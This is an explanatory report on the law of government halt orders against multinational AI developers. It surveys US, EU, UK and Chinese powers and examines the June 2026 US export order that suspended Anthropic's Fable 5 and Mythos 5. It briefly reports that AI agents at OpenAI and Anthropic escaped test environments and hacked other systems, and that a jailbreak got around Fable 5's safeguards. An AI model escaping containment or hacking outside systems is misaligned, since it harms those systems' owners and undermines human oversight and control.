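# Multinational AI Developers Under Conflicting National Halt Orders

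## How can one AI developer come under several governments' halt orders?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Few operate in only one country. A developer may have its head office in one country, many of its researchers in a second, and data centres in those two and a third. Google DeepMind, for instance, has its headquarters in London and an American parent company. Each country has its own laws and part of the company within its borders, so each can give the company orders.

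A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop training, running, releasing or giving access to an AI system. An order to continue is a binding government instruction to keep working on or supplying a system, or to disobey another state's halt order. Governments also make requests that are not binding. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, recounts that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the US government's request. OpenAI complied under protest, and the delay was based on voluntary agreements. Such a request can be hard to refuse, but refusing it breaks no law, and complying with it gives a company no legal excuse for disobeying a second government that orders the opposite.

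### What a halt order can stop

Developers train and run their models on compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Training produces model weights, the numbers that a model learns. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them and, with the right software and chips, run the model. During training, the developer also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the training run's state from which it can resume. Once the weights exist, the company can use the model internally, release it to the public or only to chosen customers, and send the weights abroad. A government can forbid any one of these activities without forbidding the others.

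*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes three powers that an authority might need: to restrict training, inference (running a finished model), and post-training (further training that adapts an existing model). Which power matters depends on how far the developer has got. If a dangerous model already exists, a ban on large training runs comes too late to prevent it, and the authority has to control who runs it.

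Developers' own pauses show that one activity can stop while others continue. In November 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Separately, it will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Both steps were voluntary, but a government could order either without the other.

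The effect of an order therefore depends heavily on its wording. A ban on public release still lets the developer use the model internally, where it may speed up work on the next one. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, singles out models that can automate AI research, because they could drive rapid progress through inference alone, without a new large training run that a government could forbid. A ban on exporting weights does not cover copies that have already left the country. An order restricting who may have access can also affect many people it doesn't name. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company disabled both for every customer, though Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said its other models would stay available.

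The activities also differ in how much hardware they need, and so in how easily a state can find them. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. Training on that scale needs large buildings and a great deal of electricity. The weights of the leading openly published models, however, take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training already spreads many copies across many machines. Barnett calls verifiably deleting weights an unsolved problem. A government that orders a company to delete a model can check the disks it finds at home, but it cannot establish that no copy survives in another country.

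### One developer, several companies

An AI developer known to the public by one name is usually, in law, a group of companies. The parent company, at the top of the group, owns enough of another company to appoint and remove its directors. The company it controls is a subsidiary, a separate legal company with its own directors, which can own property, employ people, sign contracts and break the law in its own right. A branch is an office that a company has in another country, with no directors and no legal existence of its own. An order against a branch is therefore an order against the whole company, while an order against a subsidiary binds that subsidiary and may or may not bind anyone else.

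Three more roles matter for a halt: employing the researchers, owning the chips, and holding the weights. Only the company that employs the researchers can use an employer's authority to tell them to stop work. Holding the weights can mean owning the legal rights in a model or storing the copies, and different firms may do each. One company can fill all these roles, or four companies in four countries can share them.

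The chips may even belong to a company outside the developer's corporate group. According to *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction of Anthropic's finances by the investor site Augment, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have been raising roughly $36 billion in debt for a company created solely to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Under such a lease, a government that wants certain chips shut down could direct its order to the developer that uses them, the financing company that owns them, or the operator of the building that houses them.

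Perez observes that many actors control AI agents and that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. The same is true of a corporate group. An order that binds the researchers' employer does not stop the chips, and the researchers can connect to another data centre if an order binds only the owner of the one they use.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

International law gives states much broader power to make rules than to enforce them. Under customary international law, which develops from states' settled practice, a state may regulate anything with which it has a genuine connection, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*. That covers conduct on its territory, conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home or threatens its security, and what its own nationals do abroad. A US anti-bribery law, for example, applies to any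 business organised under American law or with its principal place of business in the United States. Each state's domestic law sets the tighter limits. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the country unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. So a state may, if its own law allows, order a company incorporated there to switch off chips in another country. It may not send its officers to that country to cut the power unless the other state agrees or a treaty permits it, but it can fine the company at home, or prosecute a director who lives there, to press the company to switch off the chips itself. Since these connections overlap, several states can often regulate the same conduct, and customary international law has no rule for ranking their claims.

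### Three situations

Two governments can regulate the same developer without making it impossible to obey both. Lawyers call it a true conflict only when a company cannot obey one country's law without breaking another's. The leading American authority is the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California*. The attorneys general of nineteen American states accused foreign reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) of conspiring to drive certain environmental insurance policies off the American market. The reinsurers replied that their coordination was lawful where it took place, chiefly in the United Kingdom. As Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* recounts, five of the nine justices found no true conflict, because British law did not require what American law prohibited, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both by not coordinating. The other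 four would have weighed the two countries' interests and dismissed the claims.

The majority's test is strict. A state that permits frontier training, or subsidises it, or pleads for it in public, creates no true conflict with a state that forbids it. Only a legal requirement does that. Applied to two states, A and B, the test gives these results:

| Situation | Example | Can the developer obey both states? |
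|---|---|---|
| One state halts, the other is silent | A forbids a training run; B has given no order | Yes, by stopping |
| Both halt, on different terms | A forbids training; B forbids public release | Usually, by doing neither |
| One state halts, the other orders the same work to continue | A orders a model switched off; B orders the company to keep it running for B's hospitals | No: always a true conflict |

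Orders in the middle row can still conflict, even though both are halts. Suppose both governments stop a training run, but A then tells the company to destroy the checkpoints while B tells it to preserve them for inspectors. The company cannot obey both. Deadlines can also conflict. If A wants a model shut off tonight and B requires a month's notice to users, B has in effect ordered another month of service.

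The last row applies only when both orders cover "the same work". If A forbids training in A's data centres and B orders researchers in B to continue their experiments on B's machines, the company can obey both orders. The conflict becomes unavoidable when A's order covers the whole corporate group wherever it works, or when the work in B depends on chips in A. A developer can also move from one row to another. B may issue no order on the day A acts because its ministers have not yet noticed that A's order will shut down a service in B, and within the week they may order the developer to continue.

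### An invented developer

Pellworth is a made-up company used here as an example. The parent, Pellworth Inc., is registered and has its head office in state A. It owns all the shares of Pellworth Research Ltd., a subsidiary in state B that employs most of the scientists. The group trains its models on 100,000 equally fast chips. The parent owns 60 per cent of them, in A, and the subsidiary owns 25 per cent, in B. The group rents the remaining 15 per cent, in state C, from an unrelated data-centre operator, and has no company or staff there. The parent owns the rights in the models' weights, and copies of the weights are stored on machines in all three states.

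The lopsided split has some basis in fact, since most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres, as Barnett notes. The numbers in smaller countries are growing rapidly, though.

Each state can physically control only the chips on its own territory. Police in A can seal buildings that hold 60,000 chips, but they can't reach the other 40,000, which are abroad. Those 40,000 are well within Barnett's range for training a frontier model, and even C's 15,000 exceed the lower figure. So no single state in this example can be sure of ending Pellworth's frontier training through control of hardware alone. A can still slow it badly, because the same run would take at least two and a half times as long with 40 per cent of the chips. Running a finished model is even harder to prevent, since it takes only a few chips and one copy of the weights, and each state has plenty of both.

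A has the most power over Pellworth. It can fine the parent, freeze its bank accounts and prosecute the directors and managers who live in A, and it can press the parent to halt work in B and C as well. B can do the same to the subsidiary and its directors, and most of the scientists are within reach of its courts. The parent's only assets within B's reach are its shares in the subsidiary and any money owed by customers in B. C can't punish anyone at Pellworth unless they visit, but it can order the data-centre operator to cut the power. All the operator's property is in C, so it has strong reason to comply and is unlikely to consult Pellworth first. C may therefore be obeyed soonest, even though it has the weakest claim on the company, but its order would stop only 15 per cent of the chips.

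Each chip is in only one state, so states' physical control over chips never overlaps, but their legal power over people and companies does. Suppose A orders the whole group to stop a training run and B orders the subsidiary to continue it. Pellworth as a single business cannot obey both. Its directors may be better placed. The parent's directors in A risk prosecution if they let the run continue, and the subsidiary's directors in B risk it if they stop the run. If the boards share no members, nobody need face both charges. But parents often put their own managers on a subsidiary's board. A Pellworth executive who lives in A and sits on both boards commits an offence in one country or the other whichever way she votes.

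## Which governments can order an AI developer to stop?

Conflicting orders bind a company only if each has a legal basis, and in late 2026 few statutes allowed a minister to stop a training run she thought was dangerous. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what the developer must preserve, or when it may resume work. A government without a rule on preservation will have to improvise one, which makes conflicts over checkpoints more likely.

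The European Union's AI Act requires manufacturers to build a stop button or something similar into high-risk systems, but this requirement doesn't give officials the power to use it. Governments that want to halt a developer have therefore turned to older laws on trade, war, takeovers and disasters. Most of these laws let a government control who may have a finished model, but very few let it stop the training of a new one.

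### American powers over trade and industry

The United States has relied on export control, which the Commerce Department exercises under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department can require a licence to send a controlled item abroad and then refuse to grant one. It may do this by general rule or by a notice to a single company. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export, so the department's authority extends to work inside a developer's own laboratory. Its June 2026 export-control directive against Anthropic covered the company's foreign employees.

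These controls still apply after an item leaves the United States, so a foreign company that holds controlled American chips or software may need American permission to pass them on, even if it has no office in the country. The Act also exempts the department's decisions from the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency in court. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but that is harder to win. Export controls cannot easily stop Americans from training a model on American soil for their own use, because nobody is exporting anything. At most, they can keep foreign researchers from working on it.

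The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows the US president to forbid transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Such an order could cut a developer off from foreign investors, customers or data centres. The Act is better suited to use against a foreign developer than against an American one whose own model is the danger. It also protects trade in "informational materials", and federal courts relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's orders against the video app TikTok. A chatbot developer could try the same argument.

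The Defense Production Act of 1950 is better suited to ordering a developer to continue than to ordering a halt. It lets the president make companies accept government contracts and prioritize them over other work, although most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them. A president who thought a model vital to the armed forces might use the act to make the developer keep supplying it. If another state had ordered the same work to stop, the two orders would create a true conflict. The president can also allocate materials and facilities for national defence, so he could in theory halt a training run by assigning its chips to others. That would stretch a law that Congress wrote to increase production.

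Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, creates no new power to order a halt. Under a disclaimer in section 3(c), the section does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. According to Perez, the order recognises the risks of frontier AI but does not specify who may stop a deployment. Its only firm instruction on enforcement is that the Attorney General prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the disclaimer applies only to its own section, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the Commerce Department kept its export powers. It used them about a week later.

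### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law giving the government a general power to stop AI, and the states' AI laws mostly require developers to report, assess or disclose, as Perez notes. Members of Congress have proposed several federal powers, including in the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* links the bill to the security incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test.

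*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three broader proposals, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would regulate development more closely by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and allowing the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

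The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the most drastic proposal. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), it would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people, and systems that show listed "precursor" traits.

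None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### The European Union

The EU has a standing power over finished models under its AI Act of 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market, recall it, or reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. The Act calls these measures requests, but they work as halt orders because a provider that refuses one faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

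The EU AI Act binds any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. But the European Commission's power covers only that market. An American developer can comply with a recall by withdrawing the model from the EU and keep selling it elsewhere.

The Act also does not cover research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market or into service, so the Commission cannot use Article 93 to stop the training of an unreleased model. That exemption may soon be disputed. Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the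 research exemption protects such tests. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", so the outcome may depend on whether that phrase includes a test that reached the real world by accident.

### Britain's rejected kill switch

In Britain, members of both Houses of Parliament proposed an explicit power to switch AI off. They tried to add it to a government bill that extends cybersecurity duties to more organisations, including data-centre operators. UK Parliament's official record of the bill, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), dates its introduction to November 2025 and its final Commons stage to 16 June 2026.

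Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted the first version, with support from eleven other MPs of several parties and from the campaign group Control AI. The text, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

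- a relevant computer network had suffered a security or operational compromise;
- the use or operation of an AI system had caused or contributed to it; and
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Sobel's clause covered some of what Perez found missing elsewhere. Data-centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and prevent a recurrence before restarting. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Operators could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation.

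The UK House of Commons passed the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* without the clause, and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones revived the idea in the Lords. The version in the August amendment papers was broader. It placed duties on data-centre operators and on "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale. The definition of a provider had no territorial limit, so it could have included a foreign developer. Failure to make the required preparations was an offence with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, though Britain would have struggled to enforce a sentence against managers who never came there. The offence did not expressly cover disobeying the shutdown order itself. To enforce an order, the clause relied more on regulations that could let officials close premises and turn off systems.

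Andrea Miotti, the founder of Control AI and a supporter of the power, said it would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The wording only partly supports this claim. Both versions put duties on data centres used for training, and the Lords version was meant to allow the minister to shut them down. But in both, the minister could act only after an AI system had helped to compromise a network, so a training run that alarmed the government but had not yet harmed any network would not have qualified.

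The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September 2026. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, reported the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who told the BBC that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly said that a British switch would do little against superintelligent systems built in America.

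This is a good argument against relying on a British halt to control AI worldwide, but a weaker one against using a halt in the emergency that the amendments described. If an AI system running in a British data centre were attacking the power grid, cutting off that data centre might stop the attack, whatever developers did in California. It might also fail, because the system could have copies elsewhere, but the power to cut off the data centre can be worth having even if it will not always work.

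Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposal but told ITPro that Britain's reliance on foreign technology companies already gives foreign powers a kill switch over British infrastructure. A domestic shutdown power does not keep services running when another government orders their supplier to stop.

### What the British government proposed instead

Ministers had not ruled out all restrictions. A week before the rejection, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The government had also proposed amendments, printed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, that would let a minister order an organisation providing essential services to stop using a particular supplier's products. The minister would have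 to consider the order necessary and proportionate to a national security risk. The supplier could be based anywhere, and the minister could require the recipient to keep the order secret.

An order to stop using a model is addressed to the customer. A minister could tell an electricity company to remove an American model from its systems, and the company would have to obey. The developer in America could keep training the model and selling it to other customers.

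On 19 October the government introduced another clause, aimed at AI itself. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* said the clause was meant to help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026) read it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the clause. She writes that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused, and that the bill could cover a developer simply because a British energy company or data centre used its model. Even on this reading, the clause mainly gives ministers power to investigate. Smith also worries that regulation will delay British access to new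 models, and cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI in which developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain compared with the United States.

The government's approach follows only part of the advice that experts convened at Oxford gave on an earlier plan for a British AI law. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) recommended covering foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. It also recommended that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, while keeping the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. The October clause covers foreign companies, but the government had rejected the emergency power in September.

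In mid-November the bill was still before Parliament. The Lords had defeated the government twice in October, over regular reviews of the law and a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cybersecurity (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Neither defeat created a power to shut down AI. A further major vote was due on 24 November. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree urgently that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). His call fits the government's argument that Britain can achieve little by acting alone.

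### Emergencies and takeovers

Britain already has a general emergency power that might do some of what Sobel and Clement-Jones wanted. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting energy, money or communications. The regulations can prohibit activities and requisition property. They lapse after 30 days at most, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them. The government must also show that the need is urgent and that existing law might not be enough.

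This power is wider than the rejected clauses in one respect, because the government can use it when an emergency is about to occur. Ministers who had strong evidence that a training run in Britain would soon lead to an attack on the power grid could try to stop the run. A vague fear about the next model's capabilities would probably not be enough. The regulations would apply only within the United Kingdom.

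Governments can use their powers over investment only when there is a deal. Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block, undo or attach conditions to an acquisition that threatens national security. The Act also covers acquisitions of assets such as intellectual property, and some deals between foreign companies that do business in Britain. In the United States, the president can prohibit or unwind foreign takeovers on similar grounds. A condition on a takeover could in principle restrict where the company trains its models or who may see the weights. But governments can't use these laws against a developer that is growing with its own money if nobody is buying control of it.

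### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, also concentrate on release. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules, and the Cyberspace Administration of China can have a foreign one blocked inside the country. The measures do not apply to companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. In 2020, China also added some AI technologies, such as personalised recommendation, to the list of those that need an export licence.

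### Release and training

Most of these laws apply to a model's release because they come from rules about selling or exporting goods. Training a model is a company's private use of its own machines, so market and trade regulators have little to act on until the company offers the model to someone else. Intervening at release may be too late, given Barnett's concern about models that automate AI research. The table compares the main existing powers and lists the heaviest penalty for disobedience under each Act.

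| Power | Can it stop release or access? | Can it stop training? | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Yes, for foreign users | Only indirectly, by excluding foreign staff or blocking chip exports | 20 years in prison; $1 million criminal fine per violation |
| US emergency economic powers | Yes, where there is a foreign interest | Possibly, where foreign money or compute is involved | 20 years in prison; $1 million criminal fine per violation |
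| US Defense Production Act | No, but it can compel supply | Only by reallocating chips | One year in prison; $10,000 fine |
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU | Not before release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, in an emergency, for up to 30 days | Three months in prison |
| UK investment law | Only as a condition of a deal | Only as a condition of a deal | Five years in prison; 5% of worldwide turnover or £10 million |

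Britain's power is the only existing one in the table that could plainly stop a domestic training run, but it carries the lightest prison sentence. That sentence might not deter a developer with billions of pounds at stake, though officials could enforce the regulations directly by taking over the building. The American trade laws carry much heavier sentences but are poorly suited to a purely domestic run. For now, American or EU authorities that wanted to stop one would have to stretch a law written for another purpose, persuade the company to agree, or pass a new law while the training continued.

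## How did one US order in June 2026 switch off two models worldwide?

The Commerce Department stretched one of these laws in its June 2026 directive against Anthropic, but it did so to stop people from using two finished models, not to stop training.

### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, meant for the general public, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted organisations that use it to find and fix flaws in software.

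Two days later Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that much weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

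The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration first tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment. Both accounts can be true if the request to pause came after Amazon's call.

The letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and threatened criminal and civil penalties. By that night Anthropic had cut off access to the models for every customer in the world.

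Two weeks of frequent meetings followed. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted more than 100 American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He kept the right to change the list "at any time", Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

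Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company also offered the government expanded early access to future models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### Why Americans lost access too

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign users access. It took effect immediately and Anthropic had no licence, so for the moment it worked as a ban. It covered everyone outside the United States, whatever their nationality, and foreign persons inside the country. American export rules do not count permanent residents or people granted asylum as foreign persons, so the category is narrower than the "foreign nationals" in Anthropic's public statement.

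The order itself therefore cut off access outside the United States. It left American citizens and permanent residents free to use the models at home, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners in the same city. An internet address gives some indication of which country a user is in, but not of the user's citizenship. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and could be prosecuted for a mistake, so it disabled both models for everyone.

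A list of account holders' nationalities would not have solved the problem. Many businesses use their own software to send requests to a model automatically, so an American company's account may serve employees in several countries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that such indirect use could also count as an export.

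Anthropic also sells its models through cloud companies, whose data centres are grouped into regions around the world. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to a notice reproduced by the outage tracker IsDown. Anthropic could withdraw permission to use the models worldwide, and AWS carried out its request, so the US government did not need to send an order to a data centre in Frankfurt or Tokyo.

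The table compares the people whom the letters left free to use the models with the customers who actually had access.

| Period | Model | Who needed no licence under the letters | Which customers had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 June | Both | US citizens and permanent residents in the United States | None |
| 26–30 June | Mythos 5 | The same people, plus the listed institutions, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff | Listed institutions, as Anthropic reconnected them |
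| 26–30 June | Fable 5 | US citizens and permanent residents in the United States | None |
| From 1 July | Mythos 5 | Everyone | Approved US organisations, with talks under way on others |
| From 1 July | Fable 5 | Everyone | Everyone on Anthropic's own services, with cloud platforms to follow |

According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House official, predicted that users would have to prove their citizenship. Anthropic introduced no such check before the order ended, so Americans went without Fable 5 for as long as everyone else. A company spokesperson would not say whether foreign-born staff had lost access. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* mentions estimates that 30 to 70 per cent of Anthropic's employees are foreign. That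 range is too wide to show how much damage the order did, but even 30 per cent would be a large part of the company.

### Is using a model from abroad an export?

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the Act, lets the department notify a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach certain foreign military intelligence services. The letter named users in China and Russia as a risk, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

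The department regularly sends such letters to American chip companies about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). This letter covered every foreign person, although section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries. The best defence of such breadth is that a ban limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer could use an account opened in Canada. Lutnick would still have had to explain what the officer could do with the model, but he never specified the military-intelligence uses he had in mind, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

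A more basic objection is that nothing had left the country. Someone who uses Fable 5 from Toronto sends text to a machine that Anthropic or its cloud partner controls and gets text back, but never has the weights. The department itself had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving customers remote access to software is not an export if they receive no underlying technology or source code. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and the department still had them on its website at the end of June.

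Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown infers from this that the department did not already have that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists. The three opinions are stronger evidence that the department lacked the power.

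The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could also have defended itself by citing the regulations' exemption for software that is already widely disseminated. Anthropic had kept Fable 5's weights secret, so this would work only if giving the public access to a model counts as disseminating it. The government would have found that awkward to deny after treating access as an export.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

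No court ruled on any of these questions. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Its Canadian developers working from Canada had lost access to the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company asked the court to set the order aside. It argued that no existing export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported. It dropped the suit once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

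Anthropic obeyed the order while publicly disagreeing with it, and its models were available again before any judge had ruled. The department can therefore use the same legal theory again. The next developer to receive a letter will have to decide within hours whether to obey an order that a court might overturn months later.

### The allies' response

The order affected several allied governments that were using the models or waiting for access. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access while it was evaluating both. In South Korea, work stopped on giving the national internet security agency, Samsung Electronics and other companies access to Mythos, according to Digital Today's *Anthropic Seoul office faces early test as export controls seen easing*.

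No government is known to have ordered Anthropic to keep the models running. US allies lobbied Washington instead. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). A European Commission spokesperson said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Foo and Bayer, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). Brussels then opened talks with the White House (The Next Web, 2026, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*). G7 leaders met in France that same week, but the meeting produced nothing concrete on the order, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from RUSI, a British defence think tank.

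An ally with a suitable law could have ordered Amazon to keep serving Fable 5 from its data centres in that country. That would have created a true conflict, because Amazon would have risked American penalties by obeying. The allies also had reason to wait, since an American official had said from the start that the lockdown might last only a few weeks.

Anthropic's foreign offices could not restore access themselves. The company opened its Seoul office on 17 June, during the ban. Chris Ciauri, its head of international business, told reporters there that he expected a solution within days, but he would not discuss Korean organisations' place in Project Glasswing (Yoo, 2026, *Anthropic Lands in South Korea Amid Fallout from Mythos Export Controls*). The new office had no policy officer of its own yet and relied on colleagues in Tokyo and at headquarters.

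In Europe, the order strengthened calls for home-grown AI. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. A group of British companies announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, RUSI reports, but those plans could not replace Fable 5 in June.

Not everyone had access after the order ended. On 1 July the EU's cybersecurity agency was still waiting for the Mythos access that Anthropic had offered it, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The agency also lacked the later Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic released that model without first giving it to the British institute for testing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It is unclear whether the June order contributed to those decisions.

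### The same letter to a developer with researchers abroad

Anthropic could have kept training new models throughout the ban. It was also easy to stop, because it is American and no other government was ordering it to continue. The same letter would do far more damage to a developer with most of its researchers abroad, and Google DeepMind might be vulnerable because of its London workforce.

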